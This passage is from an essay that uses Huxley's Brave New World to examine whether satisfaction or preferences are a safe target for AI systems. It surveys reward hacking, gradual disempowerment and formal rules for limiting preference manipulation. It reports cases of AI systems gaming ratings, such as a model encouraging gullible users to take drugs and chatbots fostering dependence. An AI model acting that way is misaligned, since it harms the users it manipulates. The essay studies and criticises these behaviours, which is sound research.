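This has made part of *Magical Categories* out of date. Yudkowsky argued there that the real problem was communication, because no training data could convey the boundaries of a word like "good" to a young machine. He compared hoping to do this with hoping to make a chess player by training a neural network on won and lost games. In 2017 DeepMind did roughly that with AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself and combined its network with a search through possible moves. Language models have likewise picked up ordinary concepts much more easily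 than his essay suggested, and long before becoming superintelligent.

Bostrom's case relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a machine could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that this doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and need those values to tell what is relevant. He also argues that no computer could calculate a complete utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, because too many factors interact in the real world. That would make it hard to build a perfect maximizer of anything.

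The second argument applies to a complete measure of human good, but the worry is about crude measures, which are easy to calculate. A machine can count smiles or thumbs-up ratings, and it can do damage without finding the highest possible count. Heylighen acknowledges that reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward function, is a real problem. The first argument confuses knowing about a value with acting on it. Human writing describes confidence tricks as well as honesty, and a model learns about both.

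Williams and colleagues' experiments test this distinction on a small scale. Their model's understanding of people didn't stop it from encouraging the gullible users to take drugs, and it needed that understanding to identify them. This supports Bostrom's side, though a small model trained on simulated ratings is very different from a machine with plans of its own.

Designers can now build the ordinary meaning into the score by having a second model judge whether an answer did what the user really wanted, and training on its judgments. This would rule out the drip, which Hibbard's smile recognizer could not do, but it would probably let through some influence that looks like good service. If a chatbot gradually leads a lonely user to expect less from friends and more from chatbots, a second model that rates each conversation separately might score every one as kind and helpful.

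Some researchers doubt that the comparison with a maximizer is useful. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the aim should be systems that follow instructions safely rather than pursue long-term goals of their own. The most important motivations would then be those that lead a system to reject harmful options, and the others could be somewhat wrong without causing disaster. If this works, AI would be very unlikely to stimulate people's brains with electrodes. The approach would help less against a Huxleyan outcome, since a system can't refuse an option that neither it nor its designers recognize as harmful.

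### A route without an optimizer

Everything so far assumes one system with a goal and the power to pursue it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their world without any such system. They say economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people in order to function. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and until recently ideas could spread only through human minds. As AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if each firm or government has sensible reasons for making the switch.

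Markets respond to wants in proportion to the money behind them. Suppose households spend 90 of every 100 units in an economy, so about nine-tenths of production is for them. Then AI replaces most paid work, and firms spend more and more on each other's products to run and expand their machines. If households' share of spending falls to 20 per cent while the economy grows tenfold, they will spend 200 units instead of 90. They will be more than twice as rich, but four-fifths of production will be for something else. Their wants will have less influence on what gets produced, even though nobody has changed what they want.

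Culture could drift away from people's interests in a similar way. People have always written the songs, stories and arguments and chosen which to pass on, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to spread less well. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their company, the ideas that spread may depend more on what suits those systems and the firms that run them. In the companion trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots left people wanting more AI company even as they enjoyed it less, which is a small hint of this.

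Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Whoever gains economic power can shape culture and politics, and a changed culture alters what people buy and vote for. They worry that the loss of influence eventually becomes impossible to reverse.

Hibbard's later book describes a gentler version of this future. He notes that workers' share of income had been falling worldwide for three decades, and expects ordinary people eventually to have no economic role except as owners of machines. He thinks the most intelligent minds, artificial or enhanced, will most likely provide for everyone else out of compassion. Most people would then spend their time on family, friends, sports and games. He calls this "really great bread and circuses". It includes films that viewers can enter as characters, which he expects to be very addictive.

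That sounds much like Huxley's world, but Mond's state spent heavily on keeping Epsilons content because it needed them in the factories. A society that no longer needs people has less reason to keep them content, or to keep them at all, so their comfort depends on charity or on whatever power they still have to vote and make trouble. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore as consistent with neglect as with contentment.

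If the comforts did continue, people might stop wanting what they could no longer have, much as Elster's fox stops wanting grapes he can't reach. Those who remembered having a say in things would miss it, but their grandchildren might not. This would still be a Huxleyan outcome, although no Controller had planned it.

The argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence so far that the process will go this far. People could keep their income by owning shares in the machines or voting to tax them, but this requires courts that enforce ownership and governments that listen to voters, both of which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. Much therefore depends on when voters act. Those who see their jobs disappearing may demand a share of what the machines produce, and they are more likely to get it while governments still need their taxes and labour.

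## What the novel can and cannot show about AI

People who write about AI and the long-term future mention *Brave New World* for different reasons. Zinke uses the title to describe the world her preference adjustment machine would produce, where everyone wants exactly what is already the case. The philosopher David Pearce wants to end suffering by changing our biology, and in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) he promises something better than "the shallow, opiated contentment of a Brave New World". Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, uses the novel to explain why detailed pictures of the future put people off. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for anyone imagining a better world, doesn't mention Huxley, but one of its laws is that citizens should not be the "sculpted material" of more powerful gods.

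The novel can support three arguments: that satisfaction is the wrong target for an AI system, that people might welcome a lasting catastrophe, and that a pleasant dystopia would at least be better than extinction. The last two depend heavily on the first.

### The World State as a counterexample

An engineer who proposes to maximize people's satisfaction could meet this objection:

1. A satisfaction measure, such as the share of people who say they are happy, gives the World State a higher score than our world.
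2. The World State is a worse place than our world.
3. So the measure can rank a worse world above a better one, and it must leave out something that matters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, even though the World State never existed. The claim that more satisfaction always makes a world better covers every possible world, so one imaginary exception refutes it. But few engineers would claim that much. Most would say only that satisfied people are usually doing well, and a novel can't refute that.

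In an essay on whether a good future requires getting values exactly right, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument for worrying about strange exceptions anyway. The argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong measure can agree with the right one across familiar cases. But a very powerful optimizer searches far beyond those cases, where the two may no longer agree, so the outcome it selects may be no better than one picked at random. A planner choosing among existing towns could safely rely on a happiness survey, because towns with happier residents are probably better places to live, but the survey would not be a safe guide if the planner could also build hatcheries. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, since someone still has to show when and why the two measures stop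 agreeing.

Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show what the measure leaves out. The World State lacks freedom, family, serious art, open science, and desires that people have formed for themselves. Huxley removed all of these at once, so the novel can't show which of them we miss.

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter to how well a life goes, might question how impressive the World State's score is. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, makes a related point. To a classical utilitarian, a world where everyone lives like today's most privileged people is far worse than a world optimized for positive experience. If the first world became permanent, it might count as a dystopia because most of the value people could have had would be lost.

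Suppose average happiness is 5 today and 7 in the World State, and could reach 50 with a few more centuries of research (these figures are invented). A hedonist has good reason to condemn Mond for suppressing that research and holding everyone at 7. But this doesn't answer the objection, because the hedonist still has to say that the World State, at 7, is better than our world, at 5.

### Why readers recoil

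The second premise relies on readers' judgment, and there are reasons to distrust how they reach it.

Karnofsky thinks that almost any detailed description of a very different future sounds dull, homogeneous and alien. It sounds dull because conflict and challenge give people much of their satisfaction, and homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life, which appeal to only a few people. It sounds alien because we value many things about our present lives that we can't easily name, and we notice when they are missing. His example is *Walden Two* (1948), a utopian novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose characters work about four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Nearly every sentence in a summary of the book describes an improvement, yet Karnofsky pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He also wrote or collected several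 utopias and asked several hundred people to rate them. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

If Karnofsky is right, turning a utopia into a dystopia takes little skill. Huxley only had to describe his world in detail and add officials who boast about how uniform and untroubled it is. Karnofsky also notes that John's rejection of this world is extreme. When Mond lists what the right to be unhappy would include, John claims all of it, including typhoid. Few readers would, and the argument doesn't require them to choose between soma and typhoid. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley himself called it a serious defect that he had offered John only the World State or the reservation.

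Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* goes further, arguing that even a better future would shock us. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since his time, but the present would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. We should expect to feel the same about a good future, so our disgust at a future is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

Suppose, using invented figures, that good and bad futures are equally likely, and that a detailed description would repel us in 80 per cent of the good cases and 95 per cent of the bad ones. Learning that a future repels us then raises the chance that it is bad only from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that a shocking future is likely to be good, since most possible changes make things worse. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs.

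Readers disgusted by the World State can say what is wrong with it. Technicians starve embryos of oxygen to make them stupid. The Controllers exile people who don't fit in, and they ban old books and restrict science because both might upset the social order. These are good objections, but they concern cruelty, coercion and censorship, so someone could make all of them and still think that satisfaction is the right target.

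It is also unclear how much of the World State Huxley rejected. Farrell draws on essays from the same period in which Huxley supported eugenics and suggested that dictatorship and "scientific propaganda" might be needed to save civilization from anarchy. Huxley hoped for "humanist" rulers who would use science to improve people and give them as much liberty as possible. He feared "economist" rulers, who would serve industry and want a mass market of people with as few tastes as possible, and he put these rulers in the novel. On Farrell's reading, pandering to the masses alarmed and disgusted him most. Huxley called Los Angeles "the City of Dreadful Joy", and wrote that California was the nearest thing to Utopia yet seen, but that after a day of it one began to pine for the slums of Dostoevsky's St Petersburg. Readers who share his scorn for the World State's scented films and mechanized golf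 may partly be reacting to bad taste, which is not much of a reason to think that contented people are badly off.

### Which of these features an AI system would need

The comparison with AI depends on the features that would survive if a system scored on satisfaction replaced the Controllers.

| Feature of the World State | Would such a system need it? |
|---|---|
| Rulers who put stability before all else | No. It would protect stability only as far as that kept people satisfied |
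| A caste of people bred for dull work | No, if machines can do the work |
| Exile for people who don't fit in | Not if it can please or change them, though removing unhappy people also raises an average |
| The same few pleasures for everyone | No, if it can fit pleasures to each person |
| Wants fitted to what is easy to supply | Yes, wherever this is cheaper than meeting the wants people already have |

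Huxley's economist-rulers wanted people to have similar tastes because factories made identical goods. A company running a chatbot has much less reason to make its users alike, because the chatbot can talk to one person about chess and another about horses at nearly the same cost.

In a revised World State, everyone would have an Alpha's intelligence, machines would do the drudgery, and nobody would be sent to an island against their will. The libraries would stock Shakespeare. People could choose from thousands of ways of life, and a helpful system would have slightly adjusted what each person wants so that it could satisfy those wants. Readers who were horrified by the hatcheries may be unsure what to think of this version, and some will find it attractive.

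Many would probably still object to the adjustment, particularly if the system never disclosed it. But their objection would be weaker than their objection to the society in the novel, and they would have to defend it with arguments like Elster's or Arneson's, because they could no longer point to the cruelty Huxley describes. The novel therefore gives weaker support to the claim that contentment itself can be bad than its reputation suggests. It may also mislead people about what to look for, since someone watching for castes and loudspeakers under pillows could easily miss an assistant that everyone likes.

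### The experience machine

A better-known thought experiment removes most of the distracting features. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nobody would rule you or suffer for your comfort, and your experiences could be as heroic and varied as John's Shakespeare. Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug in, and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. For instance, we want to do certain things, not only feel as if we were doing them.

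If Nozick is right, we can reject felt happiness as a complete target without relying on Huxley. But Nozick's experience machine tests something different from the World State, because it changes a person's beliefs but not their wants.

| | Does it feel good? | Do people get what they want? | Has somebody chosen their wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World State | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience machine | Yes | No, they only believe so | No |
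| Zinke's preference adjustment machine | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a woman wants to write a great novel, and Nozick's experience machine makes her believe she has. Her life feels wonderful, but her preference is unsatisfied on Zinke's definition because there is no novel. A preference utilitarian can therefore agree with Nozick that more matters than how a life feels. The World State is harder for a preference utilitarian to criticize, because its citizens really do get what they want. Both cases are objections to hedonism.

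The difference matters less for an AI system that learns from what people report, because the woman in the machine and a Beta would both give it a thumbs-up. A designer could avoid Nozick's objection by scoring the system on whether she has written a novel instead of whether she believes she has, but that would not stop a system from persuading her that she never wanted to write one.

Readers' verdict on the experience machine may also be unreliable. Someone offered the machine would have to leave their family, friends and plans, so a refusal may show only that they are attached to the life they have. We can test this by reversing the offer. Suppose you learn that you have spent your whole life in the machine, and someone offers to unplug you into a real life you know nothing about. If contact with reality mattered more to you than anything else, you should want to leave at once. Many people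 would probably hesitate, which suggests that attachment to their current life explains part of the original refusal.

Attachment to the familiar may not fully explain why people prefer a real life. If people would still choose a real life for a child who has no life yet to be attached to, even a somewhat less happy one, they must care about something besides familiarity. The attachment isn't obviously a mistake either. In Arneson's example, the man who refuses a pill that would replace his marriage and his hobbies has reasons that come from the life he already has.

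In Huxley's novel, John's mother, Linda, is the reverse of his case. She is a Beta from the World State who has been stranded on the reservation for years. She hates it, longs for soma, and takes it almost continuously once she gets home. Readers learn little from her preference, because the state formed it, just as Shakespeare and the reservation formed John's. Every character in the book has an upbringing that readers would have to discount in the same way.

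Carlsmith adds that people disagree about these cases. Yudkowsky has suggested that a future without boredom, where one perfect experience repeats forever, or without contact with reality, as in an experience machine, would lose nearly all its value. A decent number of people, including several of Carlsmith's friends, endorse such futures, though he admits that his circles are unusual. They might change their minds if they thought about it longer, but he notes that nobody has shown that people's values would converge in this way. So the second premise of the counterexample should probably say that *most* people judge the World State worse. That isn't a proof, but a designer can reasonably give it a lot of weight when choosing a target.

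### A better kind of happiness

Hedonists can either accept that the World State is better than our world and explain our reluctance as bias, or reply that Huxley described a poor sort of happiness and that we should aim for a better one.

Pearce takes the second route. His essay *The Abolitionist Project* considers electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, which seem to keep working indefinitely, but argues against everyone using them, because people in constant bliss wouldn't want to raise children and would stop responding to what happened around them. He prefers "gradients" of bliss, under which everyone always feels well but better at some times than others, so that their feelings still guide them. His model is the small minority of people psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are exceedingly happy nearly all the time and are also energetic, productive and creative. Pearce proposes using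 genetic engineering to make everyone like this. Because happier people tend to explore more, he expects such a society to be less likely than ours to stagnate, which would make it very different from Mond's.

Pearce's proposal also differs from conditioning in a way that can be put mathematically. Let u(x) be how good situation x feels to someone, on a scale from −10 to 10. Adding 20 to every situation gives a scale from 10 to 30, and

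u(x) + 20 > u(y) + 20 exactly when u(x) > u(y).

If people felt better by the same amount in every situation, they could become much happier without wanting anything different, because they would still rank any two situations as before. Huxley's nurses, by contrast, change the ranking when they shock Delta babies who reach for roses.

Yudkowsky discusses Pearce in *Serious Stories* and notes that adding the same amount to the value of every outcome changes nothing for an ideal decision-maker. Human brains have separate circuits for pain and pleasure, so it is much less clear how such a shift would affect us. He considers Orwell's suggestion that people can imagine happiness only as relief from something worse, which would make permanent happiness impossible. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and Yudkowsky has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure unbearable, which is some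 evidence against Orwell's suggestion. Yudkowsky thinks Pearce is probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible.

He still hesitates to recommend it, and suggests an alternative he calls the path of courage, which would remove the kinds of pain that destroy people and keep the kinds that don't. There would be broken legs and broken hearts "but no broken people". On the invented scale above, losing a friend might take Pearce's descendants from 28 to 12. That is a great loss, but 12 would still feel better than anything we have known. Many of us would not want to feel wonderful at a friend's funeral. If grief is part of caring about someone, a happiness measure would not capture what we lose when grief disappears.

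Yudkowsky doubts his own preference, wondering whether he likes the path of courage only because it is a smaller change. A child who grew up there, without cancer or slavery, might regard heartbreak as we regard those, and want to take the next step. He ends by saying that he doesn't know, which seems the right level of confidence and leaves Pearce's reply stronger than most critics of the World State would expect. But that reply is about what to aim at. An engineer who told a machine to maximize happiness would not get Pearce's careful gradients unless the score included the alertness, curiosity and competence that he wants to protect, and then it would no longer measure only happiness.

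### A catastrophe that people welcome

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) discusses catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential. These include extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays stuck in a terrible state "with little or no value".

According to the EA Forum entry, Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of the people in them want them:

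- Nobody wants an *undesired dystopia*. The entry borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but none of them can safely be the first to stop.
- Some people want an *enforced dystopia* and impose it on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
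- Most people want a *desired dystopia*.

The World State fits the last description fairly well, though it still relies on some enforcement, such as its islands and riot police. The entry uses a different example, from Bostrom, in which digital minds or AI agents take over more and more of the world's work until no conscious being is left. The society is rich and complicated, and its members may insist that their lives are worth living, but nothing can go well or badly for any of them. Shortform, a site that summarizes books, however, uses the television series based on Huxley's novel. The series adds an AI program that controls society.

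A desired dystopia would probably be hard to leave. Orwell's rulers have to keep suppressing people who would overthrow them if they could, and a war or a quarrel among the rulers might give those people a chance. If nearly everyone approves of the system, few people would take that chance. The same could be true of AI products on a smaller scale. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model partly because users complained, and there might be less pressure to withdraw a model that users liked.

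In the novel, such a state has lasted for centuries because Huxley stipulates that the conditioning done in nurseries and dormitories hardly ever wears off. He believed that Pavlov and Freud had made it easier than ever to manipulate the masses, but his confidence in the psychology of his day isn't evidence about how far real people can be shaped. Trials of chatbots so far have found small changes over weeks, and nobody has tested whether they would last for years, let alone generations.

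It is also debatable whether the World State has "little or no value". The EA Forum entry acknowledges that what counts as a dystopia depends on the moral theory. If preventing suffering is what mainly matters, even Bostrom's empty world may be no catastrophe, and the World State would do very well. Anyone who cites the World State as a desired dystopia has therefore already assumed that contentment isn't enough, and can't use the label to prove that satisfaction is the wrong target.

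### A fallback better than extinction

Someone who expects alignment to fail could treat Huxley's world as a lesser evil. Given a choice between endless pain, endless pleasure and nothing at all, most people would probably choose pleasure. If researchers can't build a system that does everything we want, perhaps they should make sure it at least errs towards comfort.

How attractive this fallback is depends on how much the World State is worth, which is disputed. Let extinction be worth 0 and an excellent future 100. Suppose a project has a probability *p* of producing the excellent future and otherwise ends in extinction, so its expected value is 100*p*. A guaranteed World State is better than the project when *p* is below 5 per cent if the World State is worth 5, and when *p* is below 60 per cent if it is worth 60. People who think that life in the World State is worse than no life would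 give it a negative value and never choose it.

The main difficulty with calling the World State "guaranteed" is that a powerful optimizer would be unlikely to produce such a near miss. Suppose the World State is worth 5, and an attempt to reach it would succeed one time in ten and otherwise end in extinction. The attempt would then be worth 0.5, and a 1 per cent chance of an excellent future would be better. Anyone who could aim a machine accurately enough to make the World State a reliable fallback could probably aim it at something better.

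A cruder fallback, such as keeping everyone permanently drugged, might be easier to specify. But it would give up the work, company and conversation that make the World State tolerable to imagine, and some people would rather humanity died out than lived like that. It would also be permanent, because nobody would be in a condition to reverse it if the drugged life turned out to be worse than its designers expected.

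## Scoring by earlier preferences and limiting influence

Designers who don't want such a fallback could still aim to satisfy preferences but try to stop a system from scoring higher by changing them. In the conspiracy example, pushing Bob scored well because, once converted, he approved of every later push. An obvious remedy is to score every push by the preferences he had before his conversion. Carroll and colleagues compared this rule with several related ones and found that each either allows influence that many people would object to or stops the system from doing much at all.

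How well a rule protects people depends on what has already happened to them, so it helps to test each rule on two people. The first grew up free and loves books. The second is one of Huxley's Deltas, whom nurses conditioned with sirens and electric shocks to hate books. In invented scores, the first person gives +10 to a year with books and −10 to a year without them, and the Delta gives the reverse. In this example, a system could turn either person into the other, and both stay as they are if it does nothing.

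### Starting preferences

*Initial reward* scores every step by the person as they were when the system began:

r₁(θ₁) + r₂(θ₁) + … + r_H(θ₁).

Scored by the reader's starting preferences, leaving him alone earns 100 points over ten years and conditioning him earns −100, so the system has no reason to condition him. The rule also suits people who want to hold themselves to an earlier choice. For example, Alice's assistant would keep refusing her later requests for unhealthy food.

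The same scoring would preserve the nurses' conditioning of the Delta. Her starting preferences give 100 points to ten years without books and −100 to ten years with them, so the system would never teach her to enjoy reading. If she began to like books, the system would score better by putting her off them again. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a version of Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. If he returns to his old self, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him again, although the recovered Bob gives that −100. Periodically asking him for his preferences again may not help, because a converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

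This is *preference lock-in*, which means holding a person to their present wants by preventing or ignoring later changes of mind. It doesn't require earlier manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

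The paper also describes a robot that helps someone play a cooking game, where players put onions in pots and carry plates of soup to a counter. The player starts out enjoying only carrying plates, but he comes to enjoy whatever he does, and delivering one onion would make him like both jobs equally. He would then deliver fewer plates, which is a loss by his starting preferences. So the robot's best policy is to block him from delivering an onion, even when the onion would raise their score in the game. A system that tries to satisfy someone's starting preferences can therefore have a reason to keep them from new experiences.

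Optimizing initial reward doesn't even guarantee that preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it. Suppose he now gives +10 to each year as a poet and 0 to each year of his present life, but as a poet he would give each year −10. By his starting preferences, ten years as a poet score 100 and ten years of his present life score 0. The assistant therefore encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him even though he is miserable.

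The system changed Derek's preferences even though it had nothing to gain from doing so, because the outcome he wanted most came with a change in what he wanted. Its designers might not have expected this. A defender of the rule could say that Derek got what he asked for, since he had accepted that poetry might make him unhappy. That is a fair reply to his first complaint, but it is hard to accept after nine more years of complaints, and the rule never gives them any weight.

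### Preferences without the system

People also change without any help from AI. *Natural-shifts reward* allows for this by scoring each step by the person as they would have been at that time if the system had done nothing:

r₁(θ₁ⁿ) + r₂(θ₂ⁿ) + … + r_H(θ_Hⁿ),

where θₜⁿ is the person's undisturbed state at step t. If designers don't know what that state would be, they average over the possibilities according to how likely each is. Someone who got an assistant at fifteen would have it scored at forty by the adult she would have become without it, and not by a teenager.

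The rule does better than initial reward when Bob is already converted. Without further influence, he would return to his original preferences after one step, so the rule uses his converted preferences to score only the first step and his original preferences to score the rest. The best policy is to show him one more conspiracy theory and then stop. However, if the designers restart the calculation at each step from Bob's current state, the rule always uses his converted preferences to score the next step, and the system never stops showing him conspiracy theories.

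The Delta is no better off, because her conditioning lasts for life, so her undisturbed preferences are the ones the nurses gave her. For an embryo in the hatchery, the rule gives no answer, because that person wouldn't exist without the hatchery. Derek still ends up an unhappy poet, because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone.

The rule also fails with clickbait. If doing nothing means showing only news, which would keep the user's trust, the rule gives every item the trusting user's score from the earlier figures, 12 for clickbait and 10 for a news story. Three pieces of clickbait then score 36 and three news stories score 30, although the real user would be disillusioned after the first piece of clickbait. A system designed to ignore its effects on people also ignores harmful effects such as this loss of trust.

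Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reached a similar rule with a different method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call parts of the world, such as perhaps a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating them. They draw a diagram of how an action affects the score and remove the paths that run through the delicate part, without trying to specify which beliefs or preferences people should have.

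Designers choose a default action and work out what the person's preferences would be if the system took it. They then score every other action as if it had left the person with those preferences. The score of action a is U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the person's preferences under the default action ā. Suppose a video about a scandal gives a viewer 4 points of enjoyment and makes them angrier, which adds 10 points of later viewing, while a cooking video gives them 6 points and changes nothing. Ordinary scoring ranks the scandal video higher, by 14 to 6. Holding the viewer's preferences fixed removes the 10 points that come from making them angrier, so the cooking video wins by 6 to 4.

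But if the viewer enjoyed the scandal video enough to give it 7 points immediately, the system would choose it, and the viewer would still get angrier. The method removes the incentive to change people without adding any incentive to avoid changing them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

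They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds are consistent with that, since they barely moved people's politics. The companion trial is less encouraging, because ordinary friendliness alone seems to have made people want more AI company. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, and cite a simulated recommender system in Farquhar's own paper as evidence. Experiments also can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a model of how people change.

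### Forbidding or penalizing influence

A stricter rule is to forbid influence outright. Carroll and colleagues' *constrained real-time reward* lets people score each step as they are at the time, but considers only policies that satisfy

P(θ-path | π) = P(θ-path | π_noop).

Real-time scoring is much safer when the system must let a person's preferences, beliefs and moods develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. The system can then no longer raise its score by making the person easier to please.

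Derek's assistant would now leave him alone. The reader would be safe from conditioning, and his assistant could run errands, but it could not recommend a novel that would change his outlook. The Delta's assistant could not teach her to read. Taken literally, the ban would even prevent an assistant from answering a question, since a useful answer changes what someone believes. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies the condition is to do nothing.

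An earlier project tried penalizing influence instead of forbidding it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted designers to be able to check a recommender's influence before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and clicked, and used it to predict how the same users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared the prediction with "safe shifts", changes that they trusted not to be especially harmful.

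One candidate for a safe shift was no change at all. Another was the change that would occur if users saw items chosen at random, which the researchers used as an approximation to having no recommender. Their measure of distance was

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ],

where xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is their preferences under the safe shift. The product of an item and a set of preferences is the value that a user with those preferences gets from the item. If someone now gives a video 9 but would have given it 3 without the recommender, the measure counts 6 points against the recommender.

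The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier economic research. A recommender that planned ahead pushed nearly everyone's preferences to the same point, and one that considered only the next click did so to a lesser degree. When items were chosen at random, users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure, the recommender that planned ahead scored 35% worse than the one that didn't, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for influence. The penalized recommender still kept users engaged, and the learned model predicted preference changes almost as well as if the researchers had known the true rules.

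These results are useful because they show that designers could in principle detect and reduce influence without first deciding which preferences are good. But such results are easier to get in a simulation, where the researchers chose how users changed and could check their predictions against the truth. The recommender was trained to stay close to safe shifts, so it isn't surprising that it did well on a measure of distance from them. The baseline is less neutral than it sounds, because random items come from whatever is available, which in the World State would be scented films and advertisements for country sports.

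### Unanimous improvement

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own, which they call ParetoUD. It allows influence, but only when every version of the person who could come to exist would prefer the result to inaction. If EU_θ(π) is the total that a person in state θ would give to policy π, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it couldn't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rule doesn't add up scores from different versions, so it avoids the disputed assumption that two versions of Bob use the same scale.

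The rule can approve influence that really helps a person. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher, and the AI system could persuade them to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system persuaded them to choose, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. Both kinds of persuasion pass, and the rule doesn't determine which one to choose. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, and suggest that later work could look for a fair way to divide the gains among a person's possible selves.

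But such agreement is rare, and a single objection blocks an action. Suppose the system pushes Bob k times in H steps. The original Bob scores the result at 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, and inaction at 10H. Any policy with even one push therefore fails, however much the converted Bob would enjoy it, so the system must do nothing. Derek's assistant must also do nothing, because Derek would object to having become a poet once he was an unhappy one.

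| Rule | Bob, already converted | Derek, who wants to be a poet | Diana, tired on the couch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | Keeps him converted | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her there |
| Preferences without the system | Pushes him once more, then stops | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her there |
| Ban on influence | Leaves him alone, and he recovers | Leaves him alone | Leaves her there |
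| Unanimous improvement | Leaves him alone, and he recovers | Leaves him alone | Leaves her there |

None of the four rules lets the AI trainer nudge Diana to exercise, although she would be glad of it afterwards. The last two rules seem to work for Bob, but only because he recovers when nobody pushes him, and a Delta doesn't. Unanimity prevents a system from conditioning the reader, but also from teaching the Delta, because each objects to being changed.

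The word "reachable" causes two more problems. Derek the unhappy poet will never exist if the assistant does nothing, yet he can veto its help. The better a system is at persuasion, the more versions of a person it could create, and the more vetoes it has to respect. A system that could talk people into any opinion might hardly be allowed to act. The Epsilons have the opposite problem. Technicians starved them of oxygen in the bottle, so no later treatment can produce the intelligent man who would have the strongest complaint about what happened, and he therefore gets no veto.

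Unanimity doesn't rule out unpleasant methods either. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, so the rule permits it. He now drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is worried and thinks it isn't enough. He used to score his situation at −1 and now scores it at −5.

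### Managing how preferences form

Work from 2026 starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing people, so designers should manage their influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticize the unanimity rule because it would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations. They propose a limit on influence instead. At each step t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system and those they would have under some baseline policy. Designers then require that

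Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ_max is meant to limit how fast people change.

Suppose an AI system moves someone's opinion by two points on a 100-point scale. If the change fades after a week, it uses 2 points of the budget. If it lasts for twenty-five weeks, it uses 50, because the two points count again every week. Counting this way makes sense for advertising, but teachers want their influence to last. The second limit doesn't quite work either. As written, the formula caps how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment, so a pupil who learned slowly for years would eventually reach the cap.

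Kanwal and Tran allow for teaching by letting the baseline vary, and they suggest comparing an educational system's influence with a human tutor's. That is sensible in a decent school, but Huxley's Director would presumably choose sleep-teaching as his baseline. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. The Delta's hatred of books is a similar case, and the paper leaves open how designers should recognize such cases.

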